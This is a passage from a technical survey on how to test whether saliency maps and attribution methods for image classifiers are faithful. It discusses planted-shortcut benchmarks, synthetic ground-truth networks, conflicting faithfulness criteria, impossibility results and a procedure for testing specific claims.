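VM might lower ρ only because it weakens the search, since blocking any updates leaves the program with fewer ways to raise the logit. A random filter that blocks the same share of updates in each layer would test this, much as random channel masks test whether the choice of channels matters. If the random filter also lowered ρ to about 0.36, the link with clean activity would be in doubt. Another useful comparison would be to stop the unconstrained search when its insertion score reaches VM's.

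The shape of the mask could matter as much as the limit on hidden activity. Extremal Perturbations also places no limit on hidden activity, but its masks are smooth and have a fixed area. Its ρ on VGG16 is 0.368, close to VM's 0.360. Smoothness alone may therefore prevent most of the rerouting, though it also removes fine detail.

The shapes of the maps support the same conclusion. Zhang and McMillan called a map fragmented if the largest connected piece of its top 20% of pixels contained less than a quarter of those pixels. All 100 unconstrained maps were fragmented, compared with none of the 300 VM maps and 23 of the 300 IBM maps. Running unconstrained EQO with smooth masks would show how much of the rerouting depends on these scattered patterns.

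The choice of reference image does not explain the difference. In a test on 500 images, Zhang and McMillan used the same reference image to create and test each map. Unconstrained EQO scored 0.682 on insertion against VM's 0.487 with a grey reference, and 0.888 against 0.628 with a blurred copy of the photograph. They measured only insertion in this test, so it does not show whether ρ would stay the same with a blurred reference.

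### Related methods and replication

No other group appears to have replicated the comparison or published a reply to it. Its separate parts have some outside support. *HyenaPixel* (2024) used FGVis to explain both convolutional networks and transformers, and found that the transformer maps were smoother and denser and sometimes marked plain areas such as the roof of a house. But it only applied the filter to example pictures and did not compare it with an unfiltered search.

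Research on language models also supports the broader warning about optimising a faithfulness score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that scores based on removing words are easy to optimise directly, and lists insertion among similar measures that raise the same concern. The study did not look for rerouting inside the models.

Insertion and deletion scores are still used as training targets for new heatmap methods. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to produce heatmaps that score well on both. Gradients cannot pass through pixel sorting, so the team replaced it with a smooth approximation. To discourage pixel-level shortcuts, they ranked whole regions during training and kept changing the grid that defines them.

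These safeguards act on the picture, not the hidden activity. They may work, since Extremal Perturbations does well on ρ with smooth masks. A network that learns from many pictures also has less freedom than a search that starts afresh on each one, although Schinagl and colleagues offer an optional refinement for single pictures that restores some of it. The probe and the black-image test could be run on their heatmaps with and without the refinement.

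A pixel test that makes smaller changes might allow less rerouting. For example, the test by Nieradzik and colleagues changes each colour value by a single unit. But these changes could still have large effects inside the network, because the test chooses them to do as much damage as possible, and Elliott and colleagues point out that the effect of a carefully chosen change can grow from layer to layer. Measuring ρ during the one-unit test would show whether the prediction recovers through its original channels.

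## Testing on models whose evidence is known in advance

The probe and the black-image test can expose a bad heatmap, but neither supplies a correct heatmap to compare it with. A tester can get one by controlling which evidence the classifier can use. If the only way to tell two classes apart is a mark in the corner, a map that doesn't highlight the corner is wrong, even if it scores better than every other map.

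### Planting a shortcut

The usual method is to plant a shortcut in the training pictures.

1. Add a mark, such as a small white square, to the training pictures of one class.
2. Train the classifier, and train another without the mark as a control.
3. Add the mark to test pictures of the other class and remove it from pictures of its own class. Record how often the prediction follows the mark.
4. Change a patch of the same size elsewhere, to rule out that any change would have the same effect.
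5. Compute the explanations and check whether they highlight the mark when the prediction depends on it, and leave it out when it doesn't.

Steps 3 and 4 confirm that the classifier relies on the mark, which matters because a network can ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label. Their trained network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would leave out the centre, but a tester who assumed that the network used both would mark the map wrong. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) therefore distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model, since only the features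 that influence the model can serve as the correct answer in a faithfulness test.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did part of this check in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network on these images. It classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, so the background alone was sufficient. They compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with a mask that gives all importance to the background. The structural similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods, but only 0.06 for SmoothGrad-Squared and 0.08 for VarGrad.

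They also used a looser mask, weighted by the attribution for the same background without the animal. With this mask, all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad came first. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which mask counts as correct. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82 and the input gradient 0.83, so this test does not detect the insensitivity to weights that guided backpropagation showed earlier.

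A network that can classify a picture from the background alone may still use the animal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. A heatmap that highlights the dog may therefore be right. Pictures in which the animal and background conflict, such as a bird in front of bamboo, would help show which one the network relies on. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses a similar filter, keeping only inputs whose prediction follows the planted shortcut despite contradictory evidence.

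### Making the shortcut unavoidable

Zhou and colleagues made sure that the network could predict the labels only from a planted cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. They then altered the pictures according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to one class. With r = 0.5, the label doesn't depend on the species, so a classifier that ignores the watermark is right half the time on average. Its chance of getting 95% of 200 test pictures right is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

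They measured how much of a map falls on the region F that the alteration can affect:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where s_i is the score of pixel i. If a watermark covers 5% of the picture, a random map gives about 5% and a correct one close to 100%.

The alterations were blurring, noise, a watermark and changes in brightness or hue. Zhou and colleagues tested five heatmap methods on the 70 of 100 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the methods consistently gave the altered region close to 100% of the importance. The best was SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding different combinations of regions. When the altered region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP gave it 69% of the importance on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

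When r is above 0.5, the bird contains some information about the label, so the correct share of credit for the alteration is less certain. If a perfect classifier can rely on the alteration alone, the alteration's normalised Shapley value (its average contribution to accuracy) is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8, the altered region should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP roughly followed this pattern for watermarks. The input gradient did so only for pictures that contained the watermark, and the maps did not show the pattern for other alterations.

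Maps often missed the shortcut when the evidence was the absence of a watermark. A network can classify an unmarked picture by checking that the corner is empty, so a correct map would highlight the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region where a mark could appear, in any class. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a similar result with a white square added to all the training pictures of cars. On marked test pictures, the highest point was at the square's position in 96% of gradient maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On unmarked pictures, these figures fell to 56% and 92%.

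### Hits and false alarms

A test also needs cases in which the classifier does not use the shortcut, because otherwise a map that always highlights the corner would get a perfect score. For example, if interventions show that the shortcut determines the prediction in 90 of 100 marked pictures, the other 10 can reveal that the map is wrong.

| | Map highlights the mark | Map does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
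| Shortcut used | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Shortcut not used | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The hit rate is 60/90, or 67%, and the false-alarm rate is 5/10, or 50%. When the map highlights the mark, it is right in 60 of 65 cases, or 92%. This is only slightly above the 90% expected from highlighting the mark at random, because the classifier uses the mark in 90 of the 100 cases.

Ten pictures are also too few to measure the false alarm rate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, so the map could be useful or no better than guessing. The tester needs many more pictures in the bottom row.

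The share of the map's warnings that are correct also depends on how often the classifier uses the shortcut, which may differ outside the test. If the same rates held for a classifier that used the shortcut in only 5 of 100 marked pictures, the map would give about 3 correct warnings and 48 false ones.

Recent studies vary how often the shortcut appears to produce classifiers that rely on it to different degrees. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and adds a coloured patch, a tint or a class-related background that matches the label 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. A separate test set assigns the cue at random, so a drop in accuracy there shows that the classifier relies on it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trains a classifier for each shortcut rate from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, then checks whether explanations give real concepts less importance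 as reliance on the shortcut grows. On a set of celebrity photographs, one variant of a concept-based method gave them more importance instead, and its scores had a correlation of −0.84 with the measured behaviour.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) planted a watermark in zebra pictures. When a quarter of the pictures had it, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3 among 12 image segments, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6%. When the network relied entirely on the watermark, its average rank was 1.5 and it changed accuracy by 50%. The paper treats the high rank in the first case as a way to notice subtle shortcuts. But Clark and colleagues had found that maps also highlight watermarks in networks that never learned the shortcut, so a high rank is a warning only if the watermark ranks clearly lower in a network trained without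 watermarks.

### Two objects and removable parts

Two-object tasks put a relevant and an irrelevant object in the same picture. In Yona and Greenfeld's ImageNet pairs, for example, an espresso might determine the label while a baboon is irrelevant. Their network classified about 77% of the pairs correctly among five labels, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Yona and Greenfeld made the maps for the true label instead of the predicted one. The network may also use the baboon to identify the irrelevant half of the picture. Replacing the baboon with another irrelevant object would show whether it affects the output.

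*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compares attributions between pairs of models when it is known which model relies more on a given feature. For example, an object should matter less to a network that names the scene than to one that names the object. This establishes which of the two attribution scores should be higher, but not what the correct heatmap is for either model.

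A more flexible design uses objects with removable parts. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A program can redraw the same bird without its beak, leaving no hole in the picture. The training pictures also include birds with missing parts, so such birds are not new to the network.

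To test a heatmap, the tester adds up its scores in each part, removes the parts one at a time, and compares the parts' ranking by score with their ranking by how much the logit falls when each is removed. The overall benchmark score averages this measure with two others. One tests whether the marked parts are sufficient and necessary, without including irrelevant ones. The other tests whether the map moves to the correct parts when the tester asks about a different class.

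The table gives the overall score, from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation between part scores and removal effects, converted from the published figures. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient.

| Heatmap | Overall, VGG16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, ViT-B/16 | Correlation, VGG16 | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
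| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Input × gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Integrated gradients scores well overall but only weakly predicts which part matters most. Grad-CAM narrowly leads on VGG16 and falls well behind integrated gradients on the other two networks. BagNet classifies small patches separately and combines the results, so a heatmap is close to what the network computes. It had the highest overall score, 0.90, but even its correlation was only 0.52.

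Some of the error may come from the measured ground truth, because removing one part at a time can miss parts that provide the same evidence. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses FunnyBirds to test methods related to integrated gradients on the same three types of network, and *ConEx* (2026) uses it to test concept-based heatmaps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the removal procedure to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested.

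### Setting the weights by hand

Setting a network's weights by hand removes any doubt about what it learned. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of such tests, calls synthetic models the only way to guarantee that a model behaves as intended. In the main AttributionLab task, a 17-layer network has to name the most common foreground colour in a picture. It recognises a colour value N with

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),\qquad I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

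For whole numbers, I_{>i} is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so I_N is 1 only if x equals N. The network combines three such detectors to recognise a colour, then counts the matching pixels. Every pixel in the coloured patches therefore counts equally, and the background doesn't count.

Integrated gradients passed the test when the reference image had the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed with the usual black one. DeepSHAP, a faster relative of SHAP, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for a class with evidence against it. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations passed when Zhang and colleagues considered only supporting evidence and smoothed the correct map to suit these methods. Extremal Perturbations had low precision because its optimised masks included pixels that did not support the prediction.

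A network whose evidence is known in advance can also be used to check removal tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked heatmap methods by how well they matched the correct map, then compared this ranking with those produced by three removal tests. They made the comparison with and without extra channels that produce unpredictable output when the network sees an unfamiliar colour. Sensitivity-n, in the last row, compares the heatmap scores of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing those pixels.

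| Test | Rank correlation, predictable network | Rank correlation, unpredictable on new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion ranking became almost unrelated to the correct ranking once unfamiliar colours could disturb the network. This is direct evidence for the validity problem, although trained networks may react less abruptly to unfamiliar pixels.

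Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, also checked the tests, but on trained networks. They placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Their own combined measure, ARCC, agreed best with the known shapes, and on FunnyBirds it did about as well as ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours. Average Drop, which shows the network only the marked area, had the lowest agreement on both datasets, and it gives a perfect score to a map that marks the entire picture.

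Domeniconi and colleagues took the whole shape as the correct map because the networks were about 99% accurate and the backgrounds contained no information about the class. But even a highly accurate network might recognise a square by its corners alone.

### Networks with a known pathway

A tester can only mark a pathway right or wrong if the network's internal circuit is known. The hand-built AttributionLab network would suit this test because its designers know which channels detect each colour, though they used it only to test heatmaps. It also has extra channels that are inactive on ordinary pictures but become active when a tester replaces part of a picture with an unfamiliar colour. A tester could therefore use it to check whether a pathway method mistakenly selects inactive neurons.

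Another option is to compile a program into network weights. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions Tracr, which does this for small transformers. Miller and colleagues used compiled transformers to show that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, but these models were not image classifiers.

A network can also learn a chosen circuit through interchange intervention training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) applied this to pictures containing four handwritten digits, where one digit is a pointer that determines which of the others gives the label. The training works as follows:

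1. Write the task as a small causal model with a variable for each digit, and assign a group of neurons to each variable.
2. Run the network on two pictures. Copy the neurons for one variable from the second run into the first.
3. Make the same swap in the causal model and note the label it gives.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that it gives this label too.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) explains that if the loss reaches zero, the causal model is a correct higher-level description of the network. In practice the loss may stay above zero, so a tester should repeat the swaps on new pictures.

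*InterpBench* (2024) uses a stricter version, which also stops neurons outside the circuit from affecting the output. Its set of 86 transformers provides the largest test of circuit-finding methods here. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and checks the output, was substantially better at finding the true circuits than methods that learn a mask over nodes or connections. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a method that scores connections with integrated gradients. These results concern transformers, so they don't show that learned channel gates do badly in image classifiers.

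Some image classifiers have known internal variables. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines 50 networks that read three coloured digits. If the pointer digit is below 5, the network must output whether the left digit is 5 or more; otherwise, it must output whether the right digit is. With a pointer of 3, a left digit of 7 and a right digit of 2, the answer is yes. Flipping the internal bit that encodes whether the pointer is below 5 should change the answer to no. In ten of the networks, this bit is correct but has no effect, because the output gets the pointer through a separate route. A pathway method that selects neurons by how well they match the pointer would wrongly select this bit.

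A third way to get known answers is to remove every connection in turn. *FlyHack* (2026) did this for 604 connections in a model of a fly's visual system, although the model estimates motion rather than classifying images. The paper replaces each signal with an average from other stimuli, because an average from the same stimulus puts back some of the removed information. Removing connections one at a time can still miss a connection that matters if another can take over its function.

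None of the pathway methods for image classifiers covered so far appears to have been tested against a known circuit. Żukowska and colleagues, for example, judge their vision-transformer circuits by how much of the original performance they recover. With a known circuit, a tester could also test constraints directly, by extracting pathways with and without a channel mask and counting how many true channels each contains. For heatmaps, the tester could use the AttributionLab network to check whether limiting hidden activity brings an optimised mask closer to the correct pixels.

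### Do the results apply to natural images?

Planted marks are usually small, sharp and in a fixed place, but the evidence in natural images can be spread over fur, shape and background. A heatmap method that highlights a planted white square may still fail on a photograph of a dog. *FunnyNodules* (2025), a benchmark with artificial lung nodules, states that its results do not transfer directly to real data at the level of medical meaning.

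The usual defence of these tests is that if a method can't find the only evidence in a simple picture, there is no reason to trust it on a harder one. This argument is convincing for trained networks with planted marks, but less so for networks with hand-set weights. The AttributionLab colour detector, for example, responds only to exact values, so a method could fail on it but work on the smoother responses of a trained network. In either setting, success is only weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

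Hesse and colleagues also tried more realistic images, with photographic backgrounds and textured bird parts. They found that their analysis was largely unaffected because the networks learned to ignore these additions. But although the images look more natural, the evidence in them is still a set of separate parts.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, applied the removal test to ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 16 patches and fine-tuned the classifiers on images, half of which had one random patch missing. They then removed each patch in turn and measured the fall in the logit and the heatmap's total for that patch. The score is the rank correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship. Of the 23 attribution methods in the study, the best general-purpose one on ResNet-50 was integrated gradients with uniform-noise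 reference images, which scored only 0.25. BagNet's built-in explanation scored 0.797, but the model's accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 76.9% for ResNet-50.

Some findings from the artificial birds carried over to photographs. Integrated gradients again did well among general-purpose methods, and BagNet came first. But the best reference image was black for the birds and uniform noise for the photographs, so a tester can't simply copy the best settings from an artificial dataset. Rankings can also change between classifiers of natural images. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) found that most heatmap methods reliably beat simple controls on one detector, but none did on another that labelled 96 of 100 edited frames as real.

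Planted-shortcut tests are also easier than real use because the tester knows where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations often reveal a cue that people already suspect but are less effective at revealing an unexpected one. In the sky-and-bamboo study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to rate dog classifiers from 1 (definitely not ready to sell) to 5 (definitely ready). With input gradients, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both.

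Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before explaining a real classifier. The developer trains a similar network on the same kind of pictures with a planted cue, and checks that the planned heatmap method finds the cue. The pictures are more relevant than those in a general benchmark, but, as in ROAR, the network tested is not the one to be explained. For an existing medical classifier, a dry run can rule out a method that misses a planted hospital label, but only an intervention on that classifier can show whether it uses the real label.

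## Deciding what to believe when the tests disagree

For most classifiers that need explaining, testers don't know which evidence the classifier uses, so they can't check a map against it and have to rely on indirect tests. These tests can contradict each other. Noise or mismatched settings cause some of the contradictions, but some remain even when every measurement is exact, because the tests check different claims.

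### Three criteria with three different winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three widely used criteria can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. The criteria are

$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{Comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

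where s is the score of the predicted class, φ the list of attribution scores and I a change to the input x. R is the set of highest-scoring features, x^R keeps only those features, and x^∖R removes them. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions predict the effect of a change. For infidelity and sufficiency a low value is good, while for comprehensiveness a high value is good.

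Their example has four features, which could be four patches of a picture, numbered clockwise. The class score is 20 for the whole picture. Hiding only patch 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two patches visible, the score is 1 for patches 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 4 and 1. The table compares three heatmaps. For each one, R is the top two patches, and infidelity is measured by hiding one patch at a time.

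| Map | Scores of patches 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map does best on one of the three criteria. Map A perfectly predicts the effect of hiding any single patch but comes last on the other two criteria, because patches 1 and 2 add almost nothing to the score without the rest of the picture. The same measurement, a score of 1 with only patches 1 and 2 visible, gives map A the worst sufficiency and map C the best comprehensiveness.

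The infidelity ranking can also change if the tester changes the intervention. Hiding two neighbouring patches at a time gives infidelities of 89.25 for A, 113.25 for B and 107.25 for C, which reverses the order of B and C.

### Choosing between criteria

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts do not mean that one criterion is right and the others are wrong. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a heatmap does not come with a precise claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on the marked patches, that those patches are enough to produce it, or that the scores predict the effect of each change to the image. Evaluators therefore have to specify which altered images to compare, which classifier responses support the explanation, and how to combine the results.

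They advise choosing these based on the explanation's form, the rules that apply to it and its purpose. Their main example is the notice a US bank sends to a rejected loan applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors, this counts against the Shapley ranking.

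Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss factors that matter. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Similarly, removing one dog from a photograph of two may leave the classifier's "dog" prediction unchanged. Knowing the purpose of an explanation can therefore rule out some criteria without narrowing them to a single correct one.

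Their framework covers only tests that compare the model's output on different inputs. It cannot express internal faithfulness, which they treat as a competing definition of faithfulness. To know whether a prediction ran through its original channels, someone has to test those channels, whichever output criterion they choose.

### How well the measures agree in practice

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the reliability of removal tests on a small CIFAR-10 network. They compared four heatmap methods and an edge detector on 10,000 pictures, using Krippendorff's alpha to measure whether a test ranked the methods in the same order from picture to picture:

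$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector.

The average ranking can be reliable even when alpha is low. If one method beats another on 60% of pictures, a test on 10,000 pictures will show the difference clearly, but the method that wins on average will still be worse for 40% of them. Some of the variation may also be real, since different methods may suit different pictures.

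The test that removed the highest-ranked pixels first and the test that removed the lowest-ranked first gave opposite rankings of the methods. Input × gradient, for example, came first on one test when average-coloured pixels replaced the removed ones, and last on the other. This was partly because two of the methods give negative scores to evidence against a class, so the lowest-ranked-first test removed those pixels before the irrelevant ones. Both methods did worse than random on that test across all pictures, but better than random on the 1,600 pictures that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as a warning that such measures can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are.

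In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the choice of replacement for deleted image patches matters. They ran deletion tests, in which lower scores are better, on a transformer-based classifier with 116 breast MRI test scans. They either replaced patches with one of three fixed values or used attention masking, which stops the transformer from processing the patches at all. Gradient attention rollout combines attention with gradients across layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

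| Map | Black | Scan's lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random map. The "black" value was far below anything in the scans, so the classifier probably failed no matter which patches were blacked out. With attention masking, the gap between the random map and the best methods was 0.176.

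Poolpol and colleagues also report that the order of the top two methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak, because the two never differ by more than 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap. Removing class information from Grad-CAM produced a clearer reversal. Ordinary Grad-CAM scored 0.336, better than the 0.413 for attention rollout, which does not depend on the class (lower scores are better). Grad-CAM averaged over all classes did worse than rollout, at 0.475. The averaged version also handled negative gradients differently, so class information may not explain the whole change. Still, comparing a map for one class with a map for no particular class is not a fair test of the two methods.

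*DocXEval* (2026) compared measures across several document-processing models. Five removal-based measures, including one of sufficiency, ranked explanation methods in similar orders, while infidelity was unrelated to any of them. Infidelity also showed no statistically significant differences between the methods, so its disagreement with the other measures may be mostly noise. Agreement does not prove accuracy, because measures that all hide parts of the input can share the same bias. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually produce different rankings, and that a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing measures.

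A measure can be reliable without being valid. In its tests on satellite and aerial images, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* found that the most reliable measures were those for robustness, which check whether a map stays similar when the picture changes slightly. But a map that is the same for every picture would be perfectly robust and explain nothing. Faithfulness measures had trouble with classes that cover much of the picture, such as forest, because removing some of the evidence leaves plenty behind.

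### What the impossibility theorems prove

Better measurements cannot remove every conflict. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler functions, the model's scores are the sum of those functions' scores. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include sufficiently flexible functions, as neural networks do, and that the question is about the model's behaviour on inputs close to the picture.

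One pixel is enough to show the idea. Let the reference value be 0 and the pixel's value 1, and take three functions that are all 0 at the reference and 1 at the picture:

- one rises steadily from 0 to 1
- one reaches 1 when the pixel is at 0.9 and then stays flat
- one reaches 1.1 when the pixel is at 0.9 and then falls back to 1

Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the full change in output, which is 1 in all three cases. But if each function continues in the same direction near the picture, a small increase in the pixel's value raises the first function, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. The score cannot show which of these happens. With integrated gradients or SHAP, the same argument holds for any number of pixels if the model adds up one such function per pixel.

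On some models, any given rule that uses the score to decide between two such behaviours has a hit rate no higher than its false-alarm rate. The theorem does not show that methods outside its assumptions, such as optimised masks, do any better.

Direct tests escape the theorem because they do not infer the behaviour from a score. If the question is whether small changes to a watermark affect the output, a tester can make those changes and measure the output. The answer becomes more precise as the number of measurements grows, and a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sense of the cost. To estimate an average probability to within ε with 95% confidence, it is enough to test

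$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independently chosen changes. This is 738 for ε = 0.05 and 18,445 for ε = 0.01. The answer holds only for the kind of change that the tester sampled.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose two patches always show the same thing, and two equally accurate networks each rely on a different one. A ranking that is the same for both networks must be wrong about one of the networks, unless it leaves the patches tied. This matters for claims about what networks trained on a dataset generally use, but it does not rule out a faithful ranking for one particular network.

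*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores for each feature can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. For example, if f = x₁x₂, then at the point (1, 1), setting either input or both to zero lowers the output by 1. Separate scores would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible. A single score of 1 for the pair correctly describes the effect of removing both.

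### A decision procedure

These results favour testing one specific claim over searching for the best overall score.

1. State the claim. Name the classifier, the class, the output (such as the logit) and the size of the features, and say whether the features are supposed to be necessary, sufficient or predictive of the size of an effect.
2. Choose an intervention that could prove the claim false, and write down the result that would do so.
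3. Fix the reference image, the amount to replace, the controls and the number of images before looking at any scores.
4. Compare the explanation with its control on each image, and report the average difference with a confidence interval.
5. Run the checks that any true version of the claim must pass. Reject the claim if it clearly fails one, and treat a pass as weak support.
6. If two tests still disagree, check that their settings match, then report which claim each one supports.

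Step 3 prevents a tester from choosing the most favorable setting after seeing the results. Four replacements and two removal orders give eight tests. If there is no real difference and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 34%.

Step 4 can change the conclusion because pairing removes the differences between images, as in the channel-mask comparison. Suppose two maps' scores differ by 0.02 on average over 200 images. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for each map's scores but 0.10 for the differences on individual images, the 95% interval for the average difference is −0.03 to 0.07 without pairing and 0.006 to 0.034 with it. Poolpol and colleagues give a separate interval for each method, so their intervals cannot show whether the top two really differ. Unlike a ranking, an interval also shows whether a difference is large enough to matter.

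Step 5 is asymmetric because some checks are easy to pass. Suppose a tester thinks a map is as likely to be faithful as not. If every faithful map passes a check but 95% of unfaithful maps do too, a pass raises the probability that the map is faithful only from 50% to 51%. If only 20% of unfaithful maps pass, a pass raises that probability to 83%. In both cases, a failure would show that the map is unfaithful.

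A failed check refutes a claim only if the claim requires passing that check. For example, when an image shows two dogs, a poor deletion score for one of them does not refute the claim that it is sufficient for the label "dog". Passing one check also does not make up for failing another. The AVM version of EQO did about as well as IBM when the supporting channels were removed, but it could still produce almost any class from a black image.

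For step 6, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same feature size. The tester then compares the methods' references and ways of removing features, and measures each method's approximation error against a more compute-intensive calculation. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks.

They also propose a ten-item reporting checklist for additive attributions:

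| Items | What to report |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Model and output; feature size and any changes made for display; reference |
| 4–7 | How features are removed; path or sampling method; formal properties; approximation error and randomness |
| 8–10 | Weight or label randomisation; one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known ways the method can fail |

Taking absolute values or smoothing a map for display is easy to overlook but can change the map's test results. The checklist does not require a random control or a refuting result, so a tester should add both. Its illustrative image-classifier example gives an insertion score of 0.74 with a blurred reference, but no score for a random ranking. The 0.74 is hard to judge on its own, because random maps averaged 0.53 with a blurred reference in the experiments by Nieradzik and colleagues.

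### Matching the test to the claim

In the table, "no better than the control" means the confidence interval for the paired difference excludes any improvement large enough to matter. If the interval includes both zero and an improvement that large, the test is inconclusive and needs more images.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| These pixels control the output: the prediction needs them | Hide them, and hide regions of the same size and shape elsewhere | The output falls no more than with the control regions |
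| These pixels control the output: they are enough for the prediction | Keep only them, and keep equally large and smooth random regions | The class does no better than with the control regions |
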